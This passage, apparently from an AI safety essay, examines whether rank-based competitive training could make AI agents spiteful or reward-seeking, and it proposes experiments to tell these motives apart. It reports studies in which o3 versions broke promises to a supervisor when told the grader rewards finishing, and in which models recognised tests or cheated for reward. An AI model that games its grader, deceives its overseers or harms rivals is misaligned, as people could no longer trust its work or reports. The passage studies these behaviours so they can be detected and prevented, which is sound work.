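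A system trained by rank may instead have learned to seek reward, whatever earns it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a wider family of such motives, including a wish to be deployed. A system that wants only a high reward on its current task has no lasting reason to harm anyone. But one that wants developers to choose it over other candidates would have a reason to harm those candidates whenever developers selected by rank, even if it didn't otherwise care what happened to them.

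The remaining possibility is that the agent pursues whatever task it has and treats harm as one way to accomplish it. It would attack a rival to win a contest but leave the same rival alone when asked to earn points.

The table shows how to tell these apart. In every case, an attack takes 1 point from the attacker and 10 from one opponent, and has no other effect.

| What training taught | Old game, but the task is now to earn points | New game, task is to finish ahead | New game, task is to earn points | New game, task is to earn points, but the agent believes the grader rewards a lead |
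|---|---|---|---|---|
| A habit for the old game | attacks | doesn't attack | doesn't attack | doesn't attack |
| Seek reward | doesn't attack | attacks | doesn't attack | attacks |
| Harm when useful for the task | doesn't attack | attacks | doesn't attack | doesn't attack |
| Spite | attacks | attacks | attacks | attacks |

The fourth column is the most informative about spite, because only a spiteful agent attacks there. Continued attacks in the old game, or attacks in a new game that looks much like it, are weak evidence of spite because habit would produce them too.

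An agent that doesn't attack may still be mildly spiteful. If it values an opponent's loss at a twentieth of its own gain, it will give up 1 point to destroy 30 of the opponent's points, but not to destroy 10. A vengeful agent may attack only someone who has harmed it, so some tests should let the opponent strike first. These tests should also ensure that the two never meet again and hide the agent's choice from other players. Otherwise, the agent might be retaliating to discourage future attacks.

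Retraining could also help distinguish a reward-seeking agent from a spiteful one. Redwood Research expects reward-seekers to adapt quickly when the reward changes, because they mainly have to update their beliefs about what earns it. A few games scored on absolute points might therefore stop a reward-seeker's attacks but leave a spiteful agent's mostly intact. This test could miss a spiteful agent that understands its training and behaves well to avoid being changed. Redwood Research also warns that motives can shift during use, for instance when one copy of a model adopts an ambitious goal and passes it to others through shared memory, so testing before release may not be enough.

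### What recent studies say about learned motives

The clearest evidence on any of these alternatives concerns reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run for capability that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy was taught that the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other was taught the reverse. Both were then given a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

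| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any documents, the late version broke its promise close to 87% of the time. A model with a fixed goal of finishing regardless of how would have kept breaking it, but this one mostly stopped once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also followed the grader's style preferences more, such as which quotation marks to use, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

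If rank-based training has the same effect, it would produce agents that harm others when they believe someone is rewarding harm. That is dangerous, but a developer could influence the behavior by changing what the agents expect. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval to protect another goal, which could be spiteful.

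The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to reproduce it with Olmo 3. The developers of this open model published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as dependent on the situation. They also found that models can recognize such tests. GPT-5.5, for example, treated one as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted. Teaching a belief through documents instead of stating it in the prompt is meant to make models less likely to recognize the test.

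Varied training may lead a model to seek reward in general rather than learn a separate habit for each task. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result in a simplified model, where even very rare reward-seeking can take over if training covers enough environments. For this to happen, reward-seeking must give an advantage on average and carry over between tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do.

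The same reasoning suggests that spite might spread where it rarely lowers an agent's score. Seeking reward helps in every environment, but wanting others to lose helps only where their losses improve one's own result. Spite would therefore often lower an agent's score in a mixture of contests, joint projects and solitary tasks, but never in a collection made up entirely of two-player zero-sum games. This supports Macé and colleagues' worry about filling training with zero-sum games, and it suggests that adding cooperative games could help even if the contests stay. However, neither framework has been applied to spite, and the simplified model assumes much of what would need to be shown, including how well each motive carries over.

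How far a trained disposition carries over to new situations also depends on how developers teach it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on cases much like the test's also improved the score, but didn't improve results on separate audits. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that called for beneficial traits improved behavior on dozens of other tests, some in areas the training hadn't covered, and that the gains held up under adversarial pressure.

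These results could support either answer. If practice on one kind of case carries over poorly, an agent that learned to attack in one game may behave well elsewhere, but penalizing attacks in that game may also fail to remove a wider wish to harm. If varied, realistic training can instill good dispositions broadly, varied, realistic competition might instill hostile ones. Højmark and colleagues cite studies in which models that learned to cheat for reward went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. However, those models had learned to do something their developers didn't want, whereas attacking an opponent in a game that allows it may teach a model only how to play.

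None of these studies trained agents in competition and selected them by rank. Their evidence concerns graders, ethical advice and traits that accompany correct answers. A direct test could use agents from the pool experiment proposed earlier, where some compete for survival with agents they can attack and others with agents they can't reach. Both groups would then be tested in the situations in the table. If only the first group attacked in a new game where attacks lost points, rank-based selection would be the likely cause. With language models, the experimenters could use the method of Højmark and colleagues to teach one copy that the new game rewards a lead and another that it rewards points. A spiteful model would attack in both cases, while a reward-seeker's attacks would depend on what it had been taught.

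### Would a less spiteful agent get worse deals?

Removing spite could weaken an AI's position in negotiation. Suppose A offers B a share of 10 points, and both get nothing if B refuses. A selfish B should accept even 1 point. A spiteful B that subtracts half of A's points from its own would refuse anything below 3.33, so if A knows this, A has to offer more. An AI that shares human values might therefore get worse deals from misaligned competitors if its developers made it less spiteful.

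Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small. The deal changes only if A notices that B has become less spiteful and responds. A may know too little about B's training, or may have already committed to a bargaining position. If A offers 3 points without knowing B's preferences, a spiteful B turns them down and gets nothing. They also think reducing spite matters most if alignment has failed. In that case, the AI that gets worse deals is probably misaligned, and the objection no longer applies.

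Their argument about visibility is plausible, but it also weakens one of their reasons to expect spite. They suggest that training may favor a spiteful agent because others give way to it, which also requires others to notice the spite. So the bargaining objection is most serious in the same settings where spite is most likely to arise as a bargaining tool. Developers who publish their training methods or model weights would make such settings more common.

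However, B can bargain well without spite. A firm policy of refusing any offer below 3.33 would give A the same reason to offer more, without making B want A to lose. Macé and colleagues want AI systems to be able to punish uncooperative behavior for similar reasons. But it is hard to make the policy credible when refusing a low offer leaves B with nothing, and hard for an outside observer to tell whether a refusal comes from policy or from spite.

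### Training that needs an opponent

Debate as a safety method depends on rivalry, which gives each debater a reason to point out mistakes the judge might miss. If the judge instead rated each argument separately, a debater would gain nothing by exposing a flaw in the opponent's case. If the debaters shared the sum of their ratings, both would do better by not mentioning the flaw.

Macé and colleagues therefore have a good reason to exempt debate, but the exemption leaves the reward for misleading attacks in place. A developer can limit that reward by selecting versions of a debater by how often judges reach the right answer on questions with known answers, instead of by how often the debater wins. Each debate would stay zero-sum, but a version that won by misleading judges would score worse in selection. Developers can test whether debate practice leaves a wish to harm outside debates in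 the same way as they can for any other competitive training.
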